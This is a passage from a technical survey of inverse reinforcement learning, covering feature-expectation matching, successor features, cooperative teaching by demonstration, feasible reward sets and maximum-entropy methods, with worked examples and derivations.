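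To solve the game, the algorithm gives each feature a weight and repeatedly finds the best policy for the current weights. After each round, it shrinks the weights of features on which the learner does well compared with the expert, so the others count for more. The final policy is an even mixture of the policies from all rounds. With k features, the number of rounds grows as ln k, compared with k ln k for the projection algorithm. Going from 64 to 128 features raises the number of rounds by about 17% for this algorithm and more than doubles it for the projection algorithm.

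The bound on demonstrations also improves, to 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ), where ε′ is at most a third of ε. The factor k outside the logarithm disappears because Syed and Schapire need each feature to be accurate separately, as in Hölder's inequality, rather than the whole vector to be accurate in Euclidean distance. They believe the same analysis would apply to the projection algorithm. Their number of rounds still grows as 1/ε², and Zahavy and colleagues note that methods of this type cannot do better, so away steps should be faster when the learner needs a very precise match.

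Syed and Schapire tested the projection algorithm and their own game-playing algorithm on a three-lane driving game with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection algorithm matched that rate, while the game-playing algorithm had 0.5 at the same speed. A second expert drove slowly and aimed for other cars and the grass, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road incidents per second. The projection algorithm matched both rates exactly, while the game-playing algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions or off-road incidents.

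Those last results are identical to what the algorithm achieved with no demonstrations, so in that case they seem to have come entirely from the signs of the features. If the designer had got a sign wrong, the true weights would have been outside the set the opponent chooses from, and the guarantee would have been weaker.

### Successor feature matching

Abbeel and Ng's method solves a complete decision problem in every iteration, which takes a lot of computation with neural networks and continuous movements. Many later methods train a second network to distinguish the learner from the expert and reward the learner when that network classifies it as the expert, but this training is often unstable. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by adjusting the policy directly.

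Their method relies on successor features, written ψ(s, a), which are the expected discounted feature totals after taking action a in state s and following the current policy. Averaging ψ over the starting states and the policy's first actions gives μ(π). As the Cauchy–Schwarz argument showed, the weights that best expose the difference between learner and expert point along μ_E − μ(π). The learner can compute this direction by subtraction, without training an opponent. It then changes the policy's parameters in the direction

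w·E[∇ log π(a | s) ψ(s, a)], with w proportional to μ_E − μ(π).

This makes an action more likely if it leads to features the learner currently has too little of. After each small change, the algorithm updates its estimates of ψ and μ(π) and recomputes w. If the features depend only on states, the learner does not need the expert's actions, so in principle it could learn from video or motion capture.

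Jain and colleagues tested successor feature matching on ten simulated movement tasks from the DeepMind Control suite. The expert in each task was another trained agent. The learner saw the expert's states from one 1,000-step episode and had a million steps of its own practice. The table gives average returns over ten runs. Unlike successor feature matching, behavioural cloning had access to the expert's actions, which it trains a policy to copy. The "best rival" is the highest-scoring of the five other methods on that task.

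| Task | Behavioural cloning | Best rival | Successor feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 77 | 782 | 649 |
| Cheetah walk | 371 | 919 | 945 |
| Quadruped jump | 151 | 506 | 799 |
| Quadruped run | 52 | 434 | 672 |
| Quadruped stand | 352 | 805 | 942 |
| Quadruped walk | 119 | 845 | 760 |
| Walker flip | 40 | 914 | 857 |
| Walker run | 25 | 706 | 654 |
| Walker stand | 169 | 846 | 909 |
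| Walker walk | 35 | 793 | 917 |

Successor feature matching had the highest average on six of the ten tasks. Jain and colleagues reported that its overall lead was 16% in mean normalised return, which scales each score between a random policy and the expert. It was also less affected by a weaker optimiser. On the quadruped run task, one adversarial method's score fell from 434 to 107 with the weaker optimiser, while successor feature matching's rose from 672 to 706.

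In these experiments, the learner developed its own features during training, mostly by predicting the next state. The return guarantee therefore holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, which a user cannot normally check. The choice of features clearly matters. With fixed random features, the score on walker walk fell from 917 to 244, although the score on quadruped stand was still 914.

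### Same average, different spread

Many policies can share the same μ, so matching it may not reproduce the expert's behaviour. Suppose the only feature is minutes spent in traffic, and the expert always takes a middle route with exactly 30 minutes of traffic. A learner flips a fair coin to choose between a ring road with no traffic and a city-centre road with 60 minutes. Both policies average 30 minutes and so have the same expected return for every θ, but the learner never takes the expert's route or spends 30 minutes in traffic. Maximum-entropy methods choose the most random of the policies that match μ.

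If the expert cares only about the expected number of minutes, the difference is harmless, because the expert would be indifferent between the two policies. Now suppose there is a flight to catch and 40 minutes to spare. The expert always catches it, and the learner misses it half the time. The loss from missing a flight isn't proportional to minutes in traffic, so a reward linear in minutes is wrong. Adding a feature for missed flights would fix this case, since its expectation would be 0 for the expert and 1/2 for the learner, but a designer has to think of that feature in advance.

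Even the full occupancy measure does not determine the spread of returns. Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then always arrives in the same state, where it chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The expert chooses 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so its total is always 1. A policy that depends only on the current state and time cannot react to the first reward. If it chooses 1 with probability q, its total is 0 with probability (1 − q)/2 and 2 with probability q/2, so its total differs from the expert's half the time, whatever q is. With q = 1/2, it has the same occupancy measure as the expert.

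In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove that in some three-step problems with rewards between 0 and 1, every policy based only on state and time has a return distribution at least 0.5 from the expert's. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They propose matching the whole distribution of returns, using policies that also depend on the reward collected so far. Earlier methods had considered only the expected return and the average of the worst outcomes. They mostly assume that the learner already knows the reward, which removes much of the inverse problem.

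When the linear reward is unknown, a learner that wants to match the expert's distribution of returns needs the full distribution of the feature count f(τ), not just its mean μ. The distribution of f(τ) determines the distribution of the return θ·f(τ) for every θ, and by the Cramér–Wold theorem, the return distributions for all θ together determine the distribution of f(τ). An observer who may later care about risk should therefore at least keep the feature count of each demonstration instead of averaging them. In the traffic example, averaging would hide the difference between a list of thirties and an equal mix of zeros and sixties.

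### Demonstrators who teach

So far the expert has acted as if nobody were learning from it, but a person who knows that a robot is watching may behave differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which a human knows θ, a robot does not, and both receive the human's reward.

In their smallest example, the human first makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert acting alone makes two staples. A robot that expects such an expert concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 on the first two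 items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. At the optimum, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, about 0.45 to 0.55, while an expert acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

For linear rewards, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a rule for choosing a demonstration when the robot learns from feature counts. The human picks the trajectory τ that maximises

θ·f(τ) − η ‖μ_θ − f(τ)‖²,

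where μ_θ is the feature expectation the robot would predict for an expert with weights θ. The first term is the return of the demonstration. The second penalises a demonstration whose feature count would point the robot towards other weights, and η sets the balance between the two. With η = 0, the rule gives an ordinary expert demonstration. The penalty is needed because the robot compares a single trajectory with an average over many possible ones.

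They tested the rule on a simulated grid with either 3 or 10 features, and simulated the human as well. After one demonstration, the robot estimated θ with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and then acted from a random starting position. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, instructive demonstrations led to less regret and more accurate reward estimates than expert ones (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 on every measure). In one case, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The instructive demonstration visited both high-reward areas.

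The benefit also depended on how rational the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at intermediate levels. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from the demonstration, and one that expected perfect behaviour could not distinguish the many values of θ that lead to the same best path.

The return-matching guarantee still holds for instructive demonstrations, but it is less useful. A robot that matches the feature counts of such a demonstration earns the same return as the demonstration, and the human deliberately gave up some return to teach. The robot in the experiment did well because it used the counts to estimate θ and then planned for itself. To estimate θ, it needs a model of how the human chooses demonstrations, and the usual assumption that they are optimal is now false. In a simulated cooking task in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative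 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the human sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient, because picking up any ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot about the recipe. A robot that assumes the human cooks efficiently would treat the wait as a wasted turn rather than as evidence about the recipe.

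## Optimal experts and the set of rewards that explain them

An observer who wants θ itself, and not just the expert's return, can start with the strictest assumption about the expert, that it is exactly optimal. Many rewards usually fit the expert's behaviour even under this assumption, so the natural target is the set of all rewards that make the behaviour optimal, which much of the literature calls the feasible set.

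### Ng and Russell's condition

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises this set for a known policy. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state, and number the actions so that the expert takes action 1 everywhere. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and let R be the list of rewards. The expert's value from each state is then V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The expert is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state, which means (P₁ − P_a)V ≥ 0 in every component. Substituting for V gives the theorem in the form that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes:

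(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Each inequality is linear in R and has zero on the right-hand side. The zero reward therefore always satisfies them all. Any positive multiple of an explaining reward also explains the policy, as does the sum of two explaining rewards, so the set is a convex cone. (Potential shaping is another way to change a reward without changing which policies are optimal.)

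Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward function from the set that leaves a large gap between the expert's action and the next best one, subject to a limit on the size of the rewards. They also penalised the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero. The demonstrations contain no evidence for these preferences, which come from the designer. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses a more modest constraint, ‖θ‖₂ = 1. This removes the zero reward and the arbitrary scale, but does not choose among the rewards that remain.

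### The polytope of feature expectations

With linear rewards, the set has a simple geometric description. In a finite decision process with γ below 1, the occupancy measures of all policies are the non-negative solutions of

Σ_a ρ(s, a) = I(s) + γ Σ_s′,a T(s | s′, a) ρ(s′, a), for every state s.

The left side counts visits to s, and the right side counts starts in s and arrivals from elsewhere. The solutions form a polytope, the higher-dimensional version of a polygon. Since μ is a linear function of ρ, the achievable feature expectations also form a polytope, M.

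The expert has the highest possible return under θ exactly when

θ·μ_E ≥ θ·x for every x in M.

The weights that satisfy this condition form the normal cone of M at μ_E. The environment and the features determine M, so an observer who knows these and the exact μ_E can compute the whole cone without knowing anything else about the expert's behaviour. The observer needs to check the condition only at the corners of M, because a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner.

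Suppose a courier has one parcel for the north of a city and one for the south. The first feature counts deliveries in the north, and the second counts deliveries in the south. The courier can stay at home, deliver only the north parcel, deliver only the south parcel, or take a ferry route that delivers both parcels with probability 0.6 and neither otherwise. These four choices have feature expectations (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), and M is the polygon with these corners.

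Suppose the courier always takes the ferry, so μ_E = (0.6, 0.6). Comparing the ferry with the other choices gives three conditions:

- north only: 0.6θ₁ + 0.6θ₂ ≥ θ₁, so θ₂ ≥ (2/3)θ₁
- south only: 0.6θ₁ + 0.6θ₂ ≥ θ₂, so θ₂ ≤ (3/2)θ₁
- staying at home: 0.6θ₁ + 0.6θ₂ ≥ 0

Apart from θ = 0, a reward explains the courier's choice only if both weights are positive and θ₂/θ₁ is between 2/3 and 3/2. If one parcel mattered more than one and a half times as much as the other, the courier would do better to deliver that one for certain. With each weight kept between −1 and 1, Ng and Russell's preference for a large gap leads to θ = (1, 1), although every ratio in the range explains the choice equally well.

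The size of the set depends on where μ_E lies. At a corner of the polygon, the set is a wedge of possible weights. Partway along an edge, only the outward direction at right angles to the edge remains. In the interior, only θ = 0 remains, because for any other θ the courier could shift μ_E a little in the direction of θ and earn more.

If the polytope has lower dimension than the space containing it, additional weights explain the expert. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, the components of μ have a fixed total, so giving all 64 regions equal weight makes every policy equally good and therefore explains any expert.

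### What the starting states cover

The normal cone is the set of rewards under which the expert has the highest return, averaged over starting states. This is weaker than requiring the expert to choose optimally in every state, but the two conditions are equivalent if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

To prove this, write the expected return as an average over starting states, θ·μ(π) = Σ_s I(s) V_π(s). No policy can have a value above V∗(s) in any state, and an optimal policy reaches V∗(s) in all of them at once. The expert therefore has the highest return exactly when

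Σ_s I(s) [V∗(s) − V_π(s)] = 0.

None of these terms is negative, so they must all be zero. If I(s) is positive everywhere, V_π equals V∗ in every state, and so Q_π equals Q∗. Since V_π(s) is the average of Q∗(s, a) over the expert's actions, it equals the maximum only if the expert takes only optimal actions.

If only some states can be starting states, the argument still applies at those states. The Bellman equation then extends it to every state the expert can reach from them, but not to other states.

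The deterministic two-choice example shows that the full policy can rule out weights that feature expectations allow. Suppose the expert always ends the episode at once with b, so μ_E = 0. The normal cone contains every θ ≤ 0 but no positive θ, which would make a followed by c better. Now suppose the observer also knows from the full policy that the expert would choose c at L. This choice is optimal only if θ ≥ 0, which leaves only θ = 0. Feature expectations from the original start don't depend on the choice at L, because the expert never reaches L.

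Published definitions of the set differ on this point. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) note in *Reward Compatibility* that earlier definitions needed the expert's policy in every state. Their own definition requires only that the expert have the highest return from the start, which matches the normal cone.

### When the average comes from a sample

So far μ_E has been exact. Suppose instead that the observer estimates it from 20 recordings of the courier taking the ferry, and the ferry ran in 11 of them. The average feature count is (0.55, 0.55), which lies inside the polygon, so no non-zero θ explains it, although the courier made the optimal choice every time.

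With 13 successful crossings, the average is (0.65, 0.65), which is outside the polygon. Abbeel and Ng mention that a sampled average may not be achievable by any policy, and handle this case separately in their proofs. Applying the normal-cone inequality to this point gives too wide a range of ratios, from about 0.54 to 1.86. The answer is right only when there are exactly 12 successes, which happens in about 18% of samples of 20.

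With more recordings, the average gets closer to (0.6, 0.6), but about half the time it still falls slightly short. Any shortfall leaves θ = 0 as the only weights that explain the average, because the set of explaining rewards can change abruptly when μ moves off a corner. Averaging recordings from several experts with different weights can also give a point inside the polygon.

The raw demonstrations still contain the right answer, because the courier chose the ferry and the observer knows how often it runs. The observer can recover the range from 2/3 to 3/2 from a single recording, even if the ferry was cancelled that day.

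### Half-space constraints

To use the choices directly, the observer needs feature expectations for each state and action. Let μ(s, a) be the expert's successor features, the expected feature count from taking action a in state s and then following the expert's own policy. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem in these terms. A weight vector θ explains the full policy exactly when

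θ·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every action a that the expert takes there and every alternative b. Each inequality restricts θ to one side of a plane through the origin, a region called a half-space. For demonstrations, Brown and Niekum use only the inequalities for the state-action pairs that appear in the recordings.

For the courier, comparing the ferry with a north-only delivery gives θ·(−0.4, 0.6) ≥ 0, and comparing it with a south-only delivery gives θ·(0.6, −0.4) ≥ 0. These two inequalities set the edges of the correct range.

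How much a demonstration narrows the set of rewards depends on which states it passes through. Brown and Niekum give an example with six white or grey grid cells and a finishing cell in one corner. The full policy implies that both colours have negative weights and that grey is bad enough to justify a detour. One of their demonstrations also avoids the grey cell but is consistent with equal weights for the two colours. A demonstration that starts in the top right cell, where avoiding grey requires the detour, narrows the set as much as the full policy does.

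The definition of μ(s, b) assumes that the agent returns to the expert's policy after the alternative action b. If the observer has inequalities for every state, this is enough to show that the expert's policy is optimal, because if any policy beats the expert's, some one-step change also improves on it. With demonstrations alone, the observer may not know what the expert would do after an action it never took, and the inequalities can all hold even when there is a better plan that requires more than one change.

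Both difficulties appear in the deterministic two-choice example when the expert ends the episode with b. If the expert would have chosen d in L, then μ(start, a) = 0 and the inequality for the observed choice is 0 ≥ 0, which doesn't exclude θ = ln 3, under which the expert should have chosen a and then c. If the expert would have chosen c in L, the inequality correctly gives θ ≤ 0. The normal cone gives θ ≤ 0 in both cases because it compares the expert with every policy. To get the same result from the recorded choice, the observer would have to compare choosing b with choosing a and then following each possible continuation.

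Lee and colleagues argue that one-step changes are also a poor model of how people learn from a robot's behaviour. In their example, a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, which implies that crossing mud is at least as bad as taking two steps. The standard method also considers a route that avoids the mud at first and crosses it later, which no reward in their setting would justify. They instead compared the robot's route with the best route under weights that the person might already believe. In their user study, demonstrations chosen this way improved people's predictions of the robot's behaviour on difficult tests but worsened them on easy ones. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), for example, still uses the half-space version for this purpose.

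A learner that plans with a reward from the interior of the set gets a policy as good as the expert's, but a reward on the boundary can lead to a worse one. Brown and Niekum state that only explaining rewards that are constant across states can fail in this way, but other rewards on the boundary can too. At θ = (3, 2), for example, the ferry and a north-only delivery both have return 3, so a planner might choose the north-only delivery. If the courier's true weights are (1, 1), that choice earns 1, while the ferry earns 1.2.

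### SCIRL

The SCIRL algorithm, from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012), turns the half-space constraints into a classification problem. It starts from the fact that Q_π(s, a) = θ·μ(s, a) when π is the expert's policy, so the action values have the same weights as the reward. A linear classifier scores each possible label by a weighted sum of inputs and picks the label with the highest score. SCIRL treats states as the examples and actions as the labels, and uses an estimate of μ(s, a) as the inputs. It trains the classifier to predict the expert's actions and returns the learned weights as θ.

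If the classifier predicts every action correctly, θ satisfies every half-space constraint at the recorded states, up to errors in the estimated μ(s, a). If it makes any mistakes, θ violates some of these constraints. Klein and colleagues tested a version that trains the classifier to score the expert's action at least 1 above every alternative, with a penalty on large weights. The zero reward fails this requirement because it gives all actions the same score.

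Their guarantee concerns how far the expert is from optimal under the learned reward:

0 ≤ E[V∗(s) − V_E(s)] ≤ C/(1 − γ) · (ε_Q + ε_c · 2γR_max/(1 − γ)),

where the expectation is over the states the expert visits in the long run. Here ε_c is the share of those states in which the classifier picks the wrong action, and R_max is the largest absolute reward. The term ε_Q measures how unevenly errors in the estimated μ(s, a) affect the scores of different actions. C measures how much more often another policy could visit a state than the expert does. If another policy can reach a state that the expert never visits, C is infinite and the bound says nothing.

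The zero reward satisfies the bound trivially. Klein and colleagues reply that training is very unlikely to produce zero weights, because a classifier with zero weights would guess at random and, with five actions, be wrong 80% of the time.

SCIRL doesn't solve for an optimal policy during training, but it does need μ(s, b) for actions the expert didn't take. If the observer knows the dynamics, computing these vectors takes about as much computation as evaluating one policy. If the observer has only the expert's recordings, Klein and colleagues suggest assuming that any other action merely delays the expert's action by one step, so that μ(s, b) = γμ(s, a). The guarantee does not cover this shortcut. The shortcut also greatly weakens the constraints, reducing them to (1 − γ)θ·μ(s, a) ≥ 0, which only requires that whatever the expert went on to do had a non-negative return.

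Even so, the shortcut worked well on a simulated three-lane highway. The expert's reward favoured speed, penalised leaving the road, and penalised collisions more heavily. The learner used 729 features, one for each combination of the car's position, its speed and the position of the nearest other car. With about 100 recorded transitions, SCIRL performed about as well as Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, which had the exact model and ran for 70 iterations. Both came close to the expert. An ordinary classifier trained on 400 transitions did worse than SCIRL trained on about ten. One run of SCIRL on 400 transitions was roughly a hundred times faster than the projection algorithm.

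### Large state spaces

SCIRL returns a single reward. Estimating the whole set is much harder, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, show. They study linear Markov decision processes, in which the transition probabilities as well as the rewards are linear in known features:

T(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·ν(s′), with ν unknown.

This is a strong assumption that often makes the amount of data an algorithm needs depend on the number of features instead of the number of states, but it doesn't do so here. Lazzati and colleagues prove that any algorithm that reliably estimates the set to a given accuracy needs a number of expert samples at least proportional to the number of states, even if the expert is deterministic and the algorithm can query the expert's action in any state.

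A simple case shows how one state can matter so much. Suppose an expert lands at random in one of S states and chooses between an action with feature 1 and an action with feature 0. (A linear Markov decision process would also need a constant feature, which doesn't affect any choice here.) If the expert always chooses the action with feature 1, every θ ≥ 0 explains its behavior. If it chooses the other action in one state, only θ = 0 does. An observer has to check nearly every state to distinguish these two experts. Their feature expectations are 1 and 1 − 1/S, so when S is large, a tiny change in μ again shrinks the set from all θ ≥ 0 to θ = 0 alone.

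An algorithm that already has the expert's exact policy avoids this difficulty. It only needs to explore the environment, and the number of episodes this takes depends on the number of features and the length of an episode.

Lazzati and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a reward explains the expert with a measure they call rewards compatibility. For a reward r, they compute

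C(r) = J∗(r) − J_E(r),

where J∗(r) is the best possible expected return under r and J_E(r) is the expert's. A reward explains the expert exactly when C(r) = 0, and small values mean that the expert is nearly optimal.

In their example, an expert likes cake and hates soup but always picks a muffin over either. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for cake and −1 for soup does not explain this choice, but its C is only 0.01. A reward of −1 for the muffin and cake and 1 for soup has C = 2. C still can't show how the expert ranks the options it rejected, because a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for cake and 1 for soup also has C = 0.01.

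For linear rewards, C = max_x∈M θ·x − θ·μ_E, so the observer again needs only the feature expectations from the demonstrations. An error in μ_E now changes C by at most ‖θ‖₂ times the size of the error. Suppose the observer has the courier's unlucky sample, with average (0.55, 0.55), fixes the larger weight at 1 in absolute value, and accepts any θ with C ≤ 0.1. The accepted weight ratios run from about 0.64 to 1.57, close to the correct range of 0.67 to 1.5.

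Fixing the scale matters, because halving a reward halves C, and the zero reward always has C = 0.

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, takes a proposed reward and decides whether C is below a chosen threshold. It explores the environment to estimate J∗ and uses the demonstrations to estimate J_E. When rewards are linear, it keeps only the expert's average features. (The weights may change from step to step, so this means a separate average for each step.) With d features and episodes of H steps, estimating C to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ takes on the order of

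(H³d/ε²) · log(1/δ)

expert trajectories, ignoring further logarithmic factors. The number of states does not appear. The result is purely theoretical, and Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that linear Markov decision processes are too restrictive for many real problems.

*Reward Compatibility* extends the method to suboptimal experts. If the observer knows that the expert falls short of the best return by at least L and at most U, the rewards that explain the demonstrations are those with C between L and U. A positive L rules out the zero reward, because every expert is optimal under it.

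## Randomising experts and the likelihood of their demonstrations

If the observer assumes that the expert never takes a suboptimal action, one mistake in the recordings can rule out the expert's true reward. A soft-optimal expert, which also values the entropy of its choices, takes every available action with positive probability. Under this model, a mistake only makes some weights θ less likely, and the observer can compare weights by how probable they make the demonstrations. In what follows, γ = 1 and every episode ends after a finite number of steps.

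### The most random policy that matches

Many policies can match μ_E, so the learner needs a way to choose among them. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random one, a method they called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This work introduced soft-optimal experts to inverse reinforcement learning.

In the deterministic two-choice example, suppose again that the expert always chooses a and then chooses c half the time, so μ_E = 1/2. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matched this value with a mixture that chooses b half the time. The maximum-entropy policy achieves the same μ in a third way.

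| Policy | Probability of b | Probability of a, L, c | Probability of a, L, d | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Abbeel and Ng's mixture | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Maximum entropy | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.04 |

The argument for the third policy is that choosing it requires no assumption beyond the matched average. Gleave and Toyer give a more formal version, in which a predictor assigns probabilities to the expert's behaviour and is scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If an opponent may choose any behaviour with the right feature expectation, the maximum-entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case expected loss.

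In a random environment, the entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts. One comes from the agent's choices and the other from the transitions. In the random version of the example, taking a adds up to ln 2 of entropy from the coin flip between L and R alone, so a learner that maximised the total would favour gambles just because their outcomes are uncertain. In 2010, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey replaced the total with the causal entropy,

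H(π) = E_π[−Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

which counts only the randomness of each choice given what the agent knows when it makes it. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, the two entropies are equal, and so are the 2008 and 2010 methods.

Using maximum entropy to break ties requires no assumption about how the expert chooses. But to use the demonstrations as evidence about θ, the observer has to assume that the expert really does choose with the maximum-entropy probabilities. Economists derive the same probabilities without assuming that anyone randomises. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, each option's value includes a shock that the decision maker sees and the observer doesn't. The shocks are drawn from an extreme-value distribution, and the decision maker picks the option with the highest value, shock included, so the choices are optimal but look random to the observer.

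### The soft Bellman recursion

To find the soft-optimal policy, work backwards from the last step. Suppose that each action in state s has a value Q(s, a), which already includes everything that happens afterwards. The expert picks action probabilities π to maximise the average of Q plus β times the entropy of π. Define

V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/β) and π_θ(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

Substituting Q = V + β log π_θ into the expert's objective gives, for any π,

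Σ_a π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − β log π(a | s)] = V(s) − β Σ_a π(a | s) log(π(a | s)/π_θ(a | s)).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π_θ, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is never negative and is zero only if they are equal. The expert therefore does best with π = π_θ, and its objective is then V(s). Moving back one step at a time gives the soft Bellman recursion:

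Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/β)

The recursion starts with V = 0 after the last step. It differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in using a soft maximum over actions, which exceeds the true maximum by at most β times the logarithm of the number of actions. The expert becomes optimal as β shrinks to zero. Q, V and π_θ also depend on the time if there is a deadline.

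For the two-choice example, take β = 1. The soft value of L is ln(1 + e^θ), which is ln 2 at θ = 0 and ln 4 at θ = ln 3. At the start, b has value 0. In the deterministic version, a has the value of L, so the expert chooses a with probability 2/3 at θ = 0 and 4/5 at θ = ln 3. Even at θ = 0, when the expert has no interest in the feature, it prefers a to b because a leads to another choice and the entropy term rewards having choices.

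### Fitting the weights

The 2010 method looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those with μ(π) = μ_E. The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each matching condition and combine everything into one expression:

H(π) + θ·(μ(π) − μ_E).

For any fixed θ, the policy that maximises this is the soft-optimal policy with β = 1, so the multipliers play the part of reward weights. It remains to find the right θ. For general β, let

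J(θ) = max_π [θ·μ(π) + βH(π)],

which is the soft value averaged over starting states. (In this section J includes the entropy term.) The dual problem is to minimise

g(θ) = J(θ) − θ·μ_E.

Its gradient is the difference between two feature expectations,

∇g(θ) = μ(π_θ) − μ_E.

A small change in θ affects J directly, through the reward, and indirectly, by changing the soft-optimal policy π_θ. The indirect effect vanishes to first order because π_θ is already optimal for θ, so the gradient of J is μ(π_θ). Where the gradient of the log-likelihood is zero, π_θ matches the expert's feature expectations.

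Gleave and Toyer set out the resulting algorithm. In each round, the learner runs the soft Bellman recursion backwards to get π_θ, follows π_θ forwards to get its feature expectation, and moves θ in the direction μ_E − μ(π_θ). If the learner collects less of a feature than the expert, that feature's weight goes up. In the deterministic example, μ(π_θ) = e^θ/(2 + e^θ). This is 1/3 at θ = 0, so if μ_E = 3/5, the learner raises θ until it reaches ln 3.

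With real data, the observer replaces μ_E with the empirical average μ̂ and minimises J(θ) − θ·μ̂, which we call the feature-matching loss. This loss depends on the demonstrations only through μ̂. Whether the rest of the data would have changed the estimate depends on the likelihood.

### Deterministic environments

Up to terms that do not involve θ, the log-likelihood of a trajectory is the sum of log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) over its steps. In a deterministic environment, each action leads to one known state, so the recursion gives

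β log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) = θ·φ(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

When these are added up along the trajectory, each intermediate V appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Everything cancels except the first value:

β log P(τ | θ) = θ·f(τ) − V(s₀).

If every demonstration starts in the same state, the distribution over demonstrations is an exponential family with the feature count as its statistic, so the average feature count is exactly sufficient for θ. If the starting state varies, the observer also needs to know how often the expert started in each state, because V(s₀) depends on θ differently for each one.

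The same cancellation occurs when there is a deadline and V depends on time, so the observer doesn't need separate counts for each time step. The terms no longer cancel when γ is below 1.

In the example, each trajectory has a probability proportional to exp(θf). At θ = 0 the three trajectories have probability 1/3 each. At θ = ln 3, b has probability 1/5, declining the feature (a, L, d) has 1/5, and taking it (a, L, c) has 3/5. Suppose the observer starts with equal odds on the two hypotheses. After seeing either trajectory with a count of 0, the posterior probability of ln 3 is

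(1/5)/(1/5 + 1/3) = 3/8.

Seeing a count of 1 instead raises it to 9/14, about 0.64.

The feature count is sufficient only if the expert follows the model. The expert in the table above, who always chooses a and then flips a coin, isn't soft-optimal for any θ. An observer who keeps only μ̂ would fit θ = ln 2 and couldn't tell that the model was wrong, but could see from the recordings that the expert never chose b.

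The model may also describe people poorly. Because the odds of two trajectories depend only on their rewards, the model ignores how much they overlap. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a traveller with three equally good routes, two of which share a road and split only for a short stretch near the end. The model gives each route probability 1/3. They argue that as the stretch after the split becomes negligible, people would treat the two overlapping routes as one, so the probabilities should approach 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Econometricians have studied this problem for decades as independence from irrelevant alternatives.

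Mai and colleagues' remedy changes the entropy function, which in effect lets β vary from state to state. They report that this fitted recorded taxi trips and a simulated grid better than the standard model did. However, the feature count is then no longer sufficient, even with no randomness in the environment. If β is 1 at the start of the two-choice example and 1/2 in L, declining the feature is (1 + e^(2θ))^(−1/2) times as likely as ending at once. This ratio falls from 0.71 at θ = 0 to 0.32 at θ = ln 3, so the two trajectories with a count of 0 no longer provide the same evidence about θ.

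### The transition residual

In a random environment, the expert chooses an action for the average value of the states it might lead to, and then lands in just one of them. The recursion now gives

β log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) = θ·φ(sₜ, aₜ) + Σ_s′ T(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) V(s′) − V(sₜ).

The middle term is an average, so it does not cancel with the V(sₜ₊₁) of the next step. The difference between them is the transition residual,

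δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − Σ_s′ T(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) V(s′),

which is positive when the expert lands somewhere better than expected, as judged by the soft values under θ. Adding the steps gives a decomposition that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove for very general state and action spaces:

−β log P(τ | θ) = J(θ) − θ·f(τ) + Σₜ δₜ.

The left side leaves out the starting and transition probabilities. If the starting state is random, the sum also includes V(s₀) − J(θ), the difference between the value of the sampled starting state and the average value over starting states.

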